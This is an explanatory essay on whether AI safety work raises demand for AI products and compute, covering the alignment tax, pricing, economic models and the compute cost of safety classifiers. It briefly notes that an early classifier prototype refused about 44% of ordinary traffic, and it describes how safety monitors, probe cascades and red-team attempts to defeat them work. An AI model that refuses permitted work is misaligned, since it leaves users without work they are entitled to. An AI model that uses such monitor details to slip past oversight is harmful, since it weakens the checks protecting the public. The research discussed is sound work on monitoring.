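# Does AI safety create commercial demand for AI products and compute?

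## What would it mean for safety to create demand for AI?

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm. Part of it is research on alignment, which means making a model reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The rest consists of safety features: refusals trained into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, access checks and audit logs. Developers give up some money, speed or capability to make a model safer, and researchers call this loss the alignment tax. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *alignment tax* credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with two ways of dealing with it. One is to get developers to accept the tax, through persuasion or agreements among themselves. The other is to reduce it by finding methods that can be aligned with less sacrifice.

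Some people go further and argue that the tax can turn negative, so that safety work makes the product better and customers want it. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, an essay from the software company AE Studio, compares alignment with solar and wind power, which people dismissed for decades as an expensive luxury before it began to win on cost. If that is right, safety would help sell AI and the chips it runs on.

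Whether safety creates demand for AI depends largely on what "create demand" means. People who argue that it does tend to conflate four different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. To see why, it helps to know what an AI company uses its computing power for and what it charges for.

### How developers make and sell AI

Compute refers to both the processing work and the chips that do it. Developers need it at two stages. The first is training, in which a model learns patterns from very large amounts of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, the opening phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A shorter phase then refines the model, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer. Much alignment work happens in this phase, which also turns the raw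 model into a usable product, so it is not always clear whether a given improvement counts as safety or capability.

The other stage is inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. Each answer takes compute, and newer models use more because they write out intermediate reasoning before they reply. Developers also run safeguards alongside a model in use. A typical one is a classifier, a second model that labels text as allowed or not and can block a dangerous request before the main model answers it.

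Customers pay for inference either by subscription or by the token, the unit of text that models process, often a short word or part of a longer one. In June 2026, OpenAI charged $200 a month for the Pro version of its chatbot ChatGPT and $30 per user for the business version, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model. At those rates, a request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 1,000-token answer costs 12 cents.

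Anthropic earns more from token fees than from subscriptions. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report that about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying for what they used. Their figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Many of the businesses that pay by use can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

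If safety leads people to trust a model more and so use it more, the developer earns more under token fees. Under a flat subscription, it earns nothing extra from existing subscribers and has more requests to serve.

Safety seldom has its own price. It could, because developers already charge separately for features that add nothing to capability. Anthropic, for example, multiplies its token prices by 1.1 for customers who want inference to run only in the United States. Fable 5.2's safeguards are included in the model's standard price, so price lists don't show how much customers would pay for them.

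### Who bears the harm

"Safety" covers protection against very different harms, and a customer's interest in preventing each one depends on who would suffer it. The *International AI Safety Report* sorts risks by how they arise, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. This works well for policy, but sorting by who bears the harm is more useful for understanding demand. The "malfunctions" category, for example, includes faulty code, which hurts the company that bought the model. It also includes loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, which would hurt everyone.

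Some AI failures harm the buyer. For example, a model might put a made-up figure in a client's report, leak confidential records, or give a customer an answer that leads to a lawsuit. Buyers have a strong reason to prevent these failures and already spend money doing so.

Other harms fall on the user, who may not be the buyer. People with personal subscriptions are both, but in a company the employer pays and an employee gets the misleading advice. The *International AI Safety Report* also describes slower harms to users. It cites early evidence that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking, and reports that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show increased loneliness. Users can be quite satisfied with a product that harms them in these ways.

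The remaining harms fall on people outside the transaction, and economists call them externalities. For example, a criminal can use a model to write malicious code that destroys a stranger's files. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds the same pattern in carbon emissions, misinformation and other harms, where AI firms make large private gains and other people bear part of the damage.

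In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit make a related distinction between direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment, in which it also serves the people its actions affect. A model can do very well on the first and badly on the second, as when it perfectly obeys a fraudster.

Fable 5.2 shows how widely the interests of an AI product's buyers can differ from those of the people its safeguards protect. Its safeguards send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable Anthropic models. A biologist with a harmless question may therefore get a weaker answer than the one she paid for, while the protection goes to people who aren't Anthropic customers. Research teams can apply for adjusted safeguards, which reduces the problem but adds some paperwork. The policy may well be right, but it gives that biologist little reason to buy.

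### Four claims about demand

The simplest claim is that buyers will pay more for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) sets out an economic model of how this could work. Businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it behaves unsafely. A safer model lowers those costs, so the provider can charge more for access. The first effect is higher revenue per customer. Use of AI need not rise, and it will fall if the higher price puts some customers off. The claim also requires buyers to be able to tell a safer model from a less safe one. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) casts doubt on this. Passengers cannot inspect aviation software, for example, and buyers who cannot assess a risk cannot adjust how much they are willing to pay to reflect it.

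A separate claim is that customers will leave a rival for a safer developer. For example, an insurer that drafts a million letters a month with one company's model might move the work to another's because it trusts the second company's data controls. The new supplier's sales staff may sincerely report that safety created the demand, but the old supplier has lost the same work, so the total number of AI-written letters has not changed. Growth at a developer known for safety is therefore weak evidence that safety increases demand across the whole market.

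The new-use claim is that people or organisations that would otherwise not use AI start using it because someone has dealt with the danger that kept them away. It also covers customers who already use AI for some jobs but hold it back from others. For example, a hospital that lets a model draft its newsletters adds new use if it later lets the model into patient records once it is satisfied with the access checks. Of the four claims, this is the one that enlarges the market for AI services. It is also the hardest to establish, because it requires showing what the customer would have done without the safety work. The hospital might have gone ahead six months later anyway, with whatever model was good enough by then.

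The last claim is that safety increases demand for chips because safety checks use extra compute each time AI is used. The checks do require more compute, but the developer buys it without customers having asked for anything more. Unless the checks lead to higher prices or more sales, or a customer or government pays for them directly, they are a cost to the seller.

### An identity for total compute

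A short formula keeps these effects apart:

**total compute = U × c × (1 + s) + T**

U is the number of uses in a given period, and c is the average compute per use before any safety checks. The safety overhead, s, is the extra inference compute spent on safety, as a percentage of what the model would use without it. T is the compute for training and testing, including alignment training and safety tests. The formula is true by definition and assumes nothing about behaviour. Its only purpose is to make anyone who says that safety raises demand for compute name the term that rises.

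| Claim | What would happen | Term that moves |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Buyers pay more for each use | None directly; the extra revenue may fund a larger T |
| Switching | Customers move from one developer to another | U rises at one firm and falls at the other |
| New use | People start using AI, or give it jobs they had withheld | U rises across the market |
| Overhead | More checks run with each use | s rises |

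The switching row assumes that the two developers use similar amounts of compute per request. If the safer developer runs heavier checks or a bigger model, total compute rises by the difference when a customer switches. Safeguards can also reduce compute use. A blocked request may use almost none, and one sent to a smaller model probably uses less than it would have on the model the customer chose.

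T is large for a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general models. According to Herrera and Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) uses a smaller total of $8.9 billion for compute, of which less than a third went to serving customers. Research takes the larger share on either count.

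Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for ordinary inference (U × c), has a safety overhead of 5%, and uses 200 units for training and testing (T), for a total of 305. If new customers raise U by 5%, the total becomes 310.25. If the overhead instead doubles to 10% and there are no new customers, the total becomes 310. Demand for chips rises by almost the same amount in both cases, but a higher overhead raises the developer's costs without giving it any more use to charge for. At a 10% overhead, the checks take 10 of the 310 units, or about 3%, plus whatever part of T goes to safety. These overheads are illustrative, not measured.

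If safety checks had added 10% to the $2.4 billion Anthropic spent on serving tokens, its costs would have risen by about $240 million, or 1.5% of its revenue. The company could have absorbed this or recovered it with a price rise that few customers would notice. A developer whose prices barely cover its compute would have to raise them by nearly 10%, at a time when, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), companies are recoiling from what AI already costs them. If such a price rise cut use by more than about 9%, total inference compute would fall despite the added checks.

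That calculation assumes the developer can get more chips, but often it can't, or can't get them soon. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* lists Anthropic among the companies that have run short of compute, which has hurt their customers. When every chip is busy, the left side of the identity is fixed, so a higher s must reduce another term on the right. With T unchanged, a 10% overhead means about 9% fewer uses. If revenue moves in step with use, which is only roughly true, Anthropic would have lost about $1.5 billion in revenue on its half-year figures, roughly six times what the same checks would have cost if it had spare chips.

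*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents an economic model in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. When all developers pay the same price for compute, a higher price increases safety only if safety responds more strongly, in percentage terms, to spending on safety than to spending on performance. Otherwise, a higher price reduces safety.

Growth at one company may add little to the world's demand for compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Anthropic had the equivalent of somewhat over 1 million Nvidia H100 chips, out of perhaps 16 million. Suppose safety alone brought Anthropic 10% more use, all of it new to AI. About a fifth of its compute spending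 goes to inference, so its compute needs would rise by around 2%, and the world's by roughly 0.1%. To matter to chip demand as a whole, safety would have to bring in new use across the industry or lead developers to train larger models than they otherwise would.

Meanwhile, the other terms are changing for reasons unrelated to safety. AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, use more tokens per task than a chatbot, and an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* names Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as the biggest driver of its revenue growth. This raises both U and c. A developer with excellent safeguards and a popular coding agent will show steep growth in compute, and that growth would be much the same if its customers had never considered the safeguards.

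## Why might safety work raise demand, and when would it fail to?

Safety work could raise demand by making a model better at jobs customers already want done. It could also make the model cheaper to use, because businesses that build on it would pay for fewer accidents. People who expect a negative alignment tax are usually thinking of better products, while the economic models discussed below are about who pays for safety and who gains from it.

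### The argument for a negative alignment tax

A full statement of the argument is AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, a companion to the company's clean-energy essay that replaces solar panels with fighter aircraft. It has four premises:

1. Some methods that researchers developed to align models also make the models better at what customers pay for.
2. Customers notice the improvement and choose the better model.
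3. Competition then forces other developers to adopt the same methods, whether or not they care about alignment.
4. Where a method is expensive at first, further investment brings its cost down.

If these hold, alignment spreads without anyone having to persuade or compel developers. AE Studio wants governments to speed this up with compute credits, grants and preferential contracts for companies that use the best methods. It concedes that not every alignment technique will pay for itself.

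The conclusion is about which methods developers adopt, and linking adoption to demand takes a further step. If one developer improves its model, customers may only switch to it from competitors, but if every developer's model improves, more jobs become worth giving to AI and total use probably rises. That growth would come from better products, and it could be credited to safety work only if the same methods also made the models safer.

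The comparison with clean energy is weakest here, because an AI developer can often keep the part of alignment training that customers like and drop the rest. By contrast, a customer who buys solar power only because it is cheap still lowers emissions. The F-16 example has a similar problem. In AE Studio's account, the designers insisted on a light aircraft when military leaders thought the idea naive, and air forces around the world then bought it because it was better in combat. A design constraint can improve performance, but in this case all of the benefit went to the buyers.

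### What human-feedback training improved

AE Studio's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed it partly as an alignment technique, and the leading developers now use it because their products would be much worse without it. RLHF is the best historical case for the argument, and its early results show which parts of "alignment" improved.

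OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, which could continue a piece of text but often ignored the user's request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. Contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how much a person would like an answer. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

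Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly indicates a model's size, to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data needed for GPT-3's original training. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying developers in January 2022, and described this as the first use of its alignment research in a product.

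These results support the premise about better products, and OpenAI's decision supports the premise about adoption. They are weaker evidence on demand, because the ratings came from about 40 contractors and neither publication reports sales. Still, human-feedback training very likely brought new people to AI, because a chatbot that follows instructions is useful to someone who would never have learned how to word prompts to get an answer from GPT-3.

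The effect on compute is less obvious than the effect on use, because alignment work that makes small models good enough can reduce demand for compute as well as raise it. Compute per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a customer who moved from the large GPT-3 to the small InstructGPT would have needed less than 1% as much compute per token. Use would have had to rise more than a hundredfold to keep total inference compute the same. Demand for chips didn't collapse, because OpenAI applied the same training to large models too and customers kept wanting the best model available.

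The safety gains were much more uneven than the product gains. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, which protects customers from being misled. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on tests for social bias. OpenAI also warned that a model trained to follow instructions might be easier to misuse, because it would follow harmful instructions too. The training therefore made the product far better for customers but gave other people little extra protection, and may have exposed them to some extra risk.

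*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) separated the two kinds of improvement more cleanly by collecting one set of human preferences for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on both. A developer could therefore stop after the helpfulness training, sell a useful product and leave outsiders less protected.

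One result from the same experiments favors AE Studio. Models trained on both sets were still very helpful despite the harmlessness training, which suggests that the tax can be small. A small tax makes it much easier for a conscientious developer to stay competitive, but it gives customers no reason to buy more. They would have a reason only if the tax were negative, and the clearest example of that is the helpfulness training.

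InstructGPT's training at first lowered its scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, but OpenAI mostly removed the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI gave a commercial reason for fixing this, saying that developers are less likely to adopt alignment techniques that make models worse at tasks people care about. Competing companies therefore adopt techniques that help the product and tend to drop the rest, including some that might matter a great deal for safety.

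### Do the newer papers show safer models?

AE Studio supports its first premise by citing ten papers, most from 2024 and 2025, as examples of alignment that is also a competitive advantage. Three of them show how loosely AE Studio uses the word "alignment".

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models to criticise answers instead of imitating them. They took 50,000 questions with answers of mixed quality, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a critique of each answer, and trained three models of about 7 billion parameters to produce those critiques. Average scores on six mathematics tests were 3.5 to 10.4 points higher than with the best imitation training, and one of the models matched another model trained with 140 times as much compute. Critique training was a better way to teach maths in this experiment, but the main tests cover mathematics, science and following instructions,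 and none of them measures whether a model is safe.

AE Studio's own summaries suggest that three other papers on the list resemble Wang and colleagues' paper. They report better accuracy in mathematics, common-sense reasoning or planning, and the claimed alignment benefit is that the model checks or refines its own work. Fewer wrong answers help customers, but if they count as alignment, so does almost any improvement in capability, and the claim that alignment improves capability becomes true by definition.

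*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a much better example because the researchers measured safety directly, and it improved together with usefulness. They trained a small model to rewrite the answers of a larger one, and tested it on 11 models. On two sets of safety questions, the version with 7 billion parameters improved harmlessness by an average of 23.8% and helpfulness by 21.9%. The abstract gives a much higher helpfulness figure, 68.9%, which matches the average from tests of empathy and reasoning.

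The gains were smallest for models that developers had already trained for safety. For the largest version of Llama 2, harmlessness rose by only 2% to 4%, and helpfulness fell by 6.6% on one of the two sets. The method also runs a second model on every request, which adds to the safety overhead. The better answers would have to be worth more to a customer than the cost of the extra inference.

The remaining paper, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), instead found "a pronounced alignment tax". As a model with 3 billion parameters was trained on human feedback, its answers scored better with the reward model, but its translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Of the remedies the researchers tried, averaging the model's parameters from before and after the training gave the best compromise, but every remedy gave up some of the alignment gain.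 Reducing the tax is useful, but a tax remained, even though AE Studio lists the result among its examples of competitive advantage.

These experiments used small models that are now far behind the best ones, so they don't show how large the tax is today. Researchers are still trying to reduce it. Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* cites two papers from 2026 that propose new ways to do so.

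### When accidents cost the customer money

Customers may also pay for safety that adds nothing to capability, if it saves them money. Tsoy models this case with one provider and several competing client firms. His example is travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency faces a fine or a damaged reputation, while the provider is unharmed in the main version of the model.

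The players move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The agencies decide how much to produce, and consumer demand then sets their prices.

Each player anticipates the later steps, so the solution starts from the last step and works backwards. The fee is set after the provider invests, so a provider with a safer model can ask for a higher fee.

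An agency's cost for each unit it sells, before the access fee, is

**cost = a + b/n^β**

where n is the amount of safety data behind its chatbot. The term a is what each unit would cost with a perfectly trained model, including any accidents that no amount of data would prevent. The term b sets the extra cost of too little safety data, and β sets how quickly more data reduces it. If β is 0.5, for instance, the agency needs four times as much data to halve the accident costs that data can prevent. Early safety work is therefore worth much more than later work, and at some point another data point costs more than it saves.

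The agency's own data is more relevant to its business than the provider's. In the model, N data points from the provider are worth only N^ρ of the agency's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 data points from the provider are worth 100 of the agency's own. But the provider collects its data once, and every agency benefits.

An agency tops up the provider's data until it reaches a target, which is

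**target = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1 + β))**

Here λ is the price of a data point, and A is how much profit the agency loses when its unit cost rises. Suppose the target is 1,000 points and the provider supplies the equivalent of 600, so the agency adds 400. If the provider raises its contribution to 700, the agency adds only 300, and the chatbot is exactly as safe as before.

While agencies are still topping up the provider's safety work, more of that work saves them data costs but does not change the accident rate, so they have no reason to produce more. If the provider charges for the saving through a higher price per token, use of the model falls slightly. The provider's work reduces accidents only once it exceeds the level of safety work that agencies would have reached on their own.

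Tsoy's main results concern whether the market produces too much or too little safety. Agencies generally invest more than would maximise the whole industry's profit, because an agency with lower accident costs can take sales from its rivals. With two agencies whose services are moderately similar (γ = 0.5 in the notation explained below), about a quarter of an agency's gain from a small cost reduction comes out of the other's profit. If β is also 0.5, each agency collects about 21% more safety data than would maximise their joint profit, but about 17% less than would be best for the agencies and their consumers together.

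The provider, by contrast, collects too little safety data, because it pays for the data before it bargains and then has to share the gain with the agencies. If the two sides split the gain equally, ρ is 0.5 and the agencies pay flat fees, the provider collects only a quarter of the amount that would maximise industry profit, as long as the agencies are still adding data of their own. The agencies would together be willing to pay it to collect more, but each bargains alone. They make up the difference themselves, so the shortfall wastes money more than it reduces safety, because each agency pays separately for work the provider could have done once.

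The model is limited to ordinary errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Harm to outsiders affects investment only if it damages the agency's reputation or leads to a penalty. The model also assumes that all agencies are alike, that AI gives none of them an advantage large enough to drive the others out of business, and that agencies know how safe the AI model is when they bargain.

The main version has a single provider, while real customers can choose between several. In an appendix, Tsoy argues that adding competitors would lower fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety, provided that switching is costly enough to keep competition from eliminating providers' margins. Models that anyone can download also lower fees.

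The model also assumes that more safety data never makes the AI less useful, because the best balance between safety and usefulness is already built into *a*. This assumption matters for AE Studio's argument because it means the results can't show that the alignment tax is zero or negative. They show what happens to investment and fees if training can move the AI towards that balance without further loss.

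### How much more would customers use?

The model also makes it possible to work out how far cheaper accidents raise use. Suppose that m agencies face the same cost c for each unit, this time including the provider's fee. The parameter γ measures how similar their services are, from almost 0 for unrelated services to almost 1 for identical ones. If each agency produces q, the price it can charge is 1 − q − γ(m − 1)q. Each agency chooses its output to maximise profit while taking the others' output as given, which leads to

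**1 − c − γ(m − 1)q − 2q = 0**

and therefore

**output = (1 − c)/(2 + γ(m − 1))**

With two agencies and γ = 0.5, the denominator is 2.5. At a cost of 0.5, each agency produces 0.20. If safety work cuts the cost to 0.4, each agency's output rises by 20%, to 0.24. Token use also rises by 20%, because each unit takes the same number of tokens.

That result holds if the provider doesn't change its fee. If the provider raises the fee by 0.05, it takes back half the saving and output is only 0.22. The table also shows what the provider would collect, assuming that the original cost of 0.5 includes a fee of 0.10. All the numbers are illustrative.

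| Situation | Fee per unit | Agency's total cost per unit | Output per agency | Provider's fee income per agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safety work | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Safer model, same fee | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| Safer model, fee up by 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.033 |
| Safer model, fee up by 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.040 |

In the last row, the provider's revenue has doubled, but customers use the same number of tokens as before. Someone who looked only at revenue would conclude that safety had created a lot of demand.

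A flat subscription avoids this trade-off between the provider's income and its customers' use. The agency pays the same amount whatever it produces, so the fee doesn't affect how much it sells. The provider could take half of the gain as a fixed fee, and output would stay at 0.24. Tsoy finds that providers also earn more and invest at least as much in safety when part of the fee is fixed. But the per-token case is closer to how Anthropic earns most of its revenue.

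More use can also mean more accidents. If accidents per answer fell by 10% and use rose by 20%, total accidents would rise by 8%. Tsoy finds that taking harm to consumers into account can even lower the best level of safety investment, because safer models increase the activity that can go wrong. This happens when much of the harm is a kind that more safety data wouldn't prevent.

### How a weak rule can backfire

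Regulation could make up for a provider's weak incentives, but a badly placed rule can make things worse. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer of a general AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. The two companies agree how to split the revenue, then the developer chooses an initial level of safety, which the specialist can raise. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

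With an equal split and no regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Each makes a profit of 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to reach 0.49, slightly less than the product's current level. Because the specialist must now reach 0.49 whatever the developer does, the developer contributes nothing. The specialist does all the safety work and stops at 0.49, so the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the rule. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's falls to about 0.005, barely enough to keep it in business.

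In this example, safety falls very slightly, but the share of its cost that each company pays changes greatly. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule of this kind backfires. They also show that a rule binding both companies can fix the problem. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the developer and 1.0 from the specialist, safety doubles and, with the same equal split, each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies couldn't reach this result with a promise alone, because the specialist moves last and would profit from doing less than it had agreed to. The rule makes the promise credible, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

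Minimum standards don't backfire in Tsoy's model. He attributes this difference from Laufer and colleagues' model to their simpler cost function and to the fact that they don't directly model competition between client firms. The timing of the bargain probably matters too. If companies fix the revenue split in advance, the developer can't charge extra for later safety work, but if they bargain afterwards, as in Tsoy's model, it can ask for part of the money its work saved clients on compliance. AI developers usually set prices after training a model, which is closer to Tsoy's order, although small customers pay the list price without bargaining. In his model, strict rules also reduce profits and might slow adoption.

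Laufer and colleagues assume that safer products earn more, and Tsoy assumes that accidents cost clients money. Both work out who would invest and who would benefit if their assumptions were true, so neither model is evidence that customers want safety.

### When every rival is equally safe

A company that is safer than its rivals can win business from them, but the advantage lasts only until they catch up. Suppose one of the two travel agencies cuts its cost from 0.5 to 0.4 by training the chatbot on its own records, while the other stays at 0.5. The safer agency's output rises from 0.20 to about 0.25, and its rival's falls to about 0.19. A quarter of the safer agency's gain comes from its rival, and the rest is new business attracted by its lower price.

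When the rival makes the same improvement, both agencies produce 0.24. The leader loses some sales, but total output rises to 0.48, from 0.44 with one safer agency and 0.40 at the start.

Something similar should happen among AI developers. If only one of them can offer a model that clients trust with refunds, it can charge a premium. Once several can, competition lowers that premium, clients keep more of the saving, and use rises further, so developers sell more tokens at a lower margin. But a developer that expects rivals to copy its safety work quickly may decide that the work isn't worth paying for, especially if it is expensive to develop.

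Car buyers have not always been willing to pay for safety. General Motors offered airbags as an option on some large cars in the mid-1970s, but gave up after selling only about 10,000 cars with them. US law later required airbags in every new car, and from then on no manufacturer could charge a premium simply for having them. Ford's 1956 advertising campaign for seat belts, padded dashboards and other crash protection is weaker evidence. Many people in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell because Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, but Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in 1955, before the campaign.

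Crash ratings address a different obstacle, which is that buyers can't judge safety for themselves. The US government began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s, which let manufacturers compete on safety without asking customers to take their word for it. Ratings lose much of this effect when nearly every car scores well. It is also hard to say whether safer cars increased total car sales, since those depend heavily on incomes, fuel prices and roads.

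Airlines depend on safety far more visibly, but they avoid talking about it. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites research by the historian Richard Popp on airline advertising. By the 1930s, airlines had unwritten rules against pictures of mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this practice in the 1980s and advertised its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people.

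Gioino argues that a company that keeps mentioning safety reminds customers of danger, and that AI companies are making this mistake. The advertising rules fit that explanation well. Pan Am's story is less helpful, because the bombing would have been a disaster for the airline whatever its advertisements had promised. The rules are also consistent with passengers caring about safety. Few people would fly if crashes were common, so safety probably supports demand for air travel as a whole, even though airlines rarely use it to win customers from each other.

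Airlines can also leave safety out of their advertising because regulators check it before anyone buys a ticket, so passengers don't need to compare maintenance records. A business that wants to connect an AI model to its customer database has much less regulatory assurance, so it has to question the supplier directly, and a supplier that said nothing about safety would probably lose the contract.

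## How much compute do safety features use?

Developers use compute for safety when they train a model, when they test it before release and whenever a customer sends it a request. Most published figures cover only the compute used on requests, and they are percentages of different things. For example, Anthropic's 23.7% and OpenAI's 16% probably describe similar amounts of checking, while a later Anthropic figure of 3.5% corresponds to an overhead below 1%.

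Much of the confusion comes from mixing up overhead, which compares safety compute with the compute used to answer requests, and share, which compares it with the total. If a model uses 84 units of compute to answer requests and its safety checks use another 16, the safety share is 16% and the overhead is 16/84, or about 19%. An overhead of 23.7% is a share of about 19%. The difference hardly matters at 1%, but checks that use as much compute as the model itself have an overhead of 100% and a share of 50%.

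### Training and testing

The safety training that outsiders can identify uses little compute. InstructGPT's human-feedback training, for example, added less than 2% to the compute used to train GPT-3. Classifiers also take little compute to train, because a developer can fine-tune a small existing model or add a small component to the model it wants to guard. In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) needed only four GPUs to train a safeguard for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

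Safety testing can involve many attempts without using much compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which people sent about 1.7 million queries while trying to defeat four versions of Anthropic's safeguards. At 12 cents each, the list price of a fairly long request to Fable 5.2, those queries would cost about $200,000. Tests in which an agent works for hours cost far more per attempt, but even a hundred times that total, or $20 million, would be only about 0.2% of the $9.7 billion cost of Anthropic's research computing in the first half of 2026.

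### Checking every request

Safeguards in a live product can use much more compute, because they run on every request. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Anthropic developed to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of what to allow and block. A model turns the list into example conversations, and the researchers train two classifiers on them. One checks the customer's request, and the other checks the answer as it is being written and can stop it partway.

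In an early prototype, the classifiers were as large as the model they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. For a later version, which covered only chemical weapons, the researchers used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and gave it many more examples of harmless content. In automated tests, this version cut the success rate of attempts to get forbidden answers from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

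Sharma and colleagues estimated that 23.7% from prices. They took 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chatbot, counted the tokens each model would read or write, and multiplied them by the prices Anthropic charges developers. The average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so nearly all the extra cost came from a small model rereading what the customer sent. Prices are a good guide to compute only if Anthropic earns similar margins on its small and large models.

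The percentage overhead also depends on how much compute the guarded model uses. If the same classifier guards a model that uses twice as much compute, the percentage halves, even though the classifier uses the same amount of compute as before.

### How a cascade saves compute

Nearly all requests are harmless, so running a compute-intensive classifier on every one is wasteful. In a cascade, a check that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second check that uses more. The first check can be oversensitive without annoying customers, because a request that it flags goes to the second check instead of being refused.

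Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the cost as

**cost = cheap check + f × expensive check**

where f is the fraction of harmless requests that the cheap check passes on. They leave harmful requests out because these make up a negligible part of traffic. Their separate classifiers have overheads of between 0.6% and 25%, depending on size. If a 2% classifier screens requests for a 25% one and passes on a tenth of them, the total is 2 + 0.1 × 25, or 4.5%.

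A probe is the check that uses the least compute. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read so far. A probe takes these existing numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. The same researchers assume an overhead of 0.1% for a probe, an illustrative figure because Anthropic keeps its models' design confidential. If a probe screens requests first and passes a tenth of them to the 25% classifier, the total overhead falls to 2.6%.

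Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, apply the same idea within the probe. Their monitor starts with the simple weighted sum and turns it into a probability that the request is harmful. If the probability is close to 0 or 1, the monitor stops. Otherwise it adds terms for pairs of activations, then for groups of three and so on, until the probability is close enough to 0 or 1 or no terms are left. This performed about as well as computing every term every time, while using only slightly more parameters on average than the simple probe. They suggest that developers and regulators could get stronger protection by using more compute to evaluate more terms.

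### What the 3.5% is a percentage of

Anthropic's newer system is a cascade of this kind. A probe reads every exchange, and if its score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The final decision combines both scores. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) reports a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic that began on 1 December 2025. In this shadow deployment, the system judged real requests without acting on its judgements. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier.

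The new system's reported relative compute overhead of 3.5% is a percentage of the compute that the previous classifiers used, not of the guarded model's compute. If those classifiers had an overhead of 23.7%, the new system's overhead is 3.5% of 23.7%, or about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the research, gives a figure of roughly 1%.

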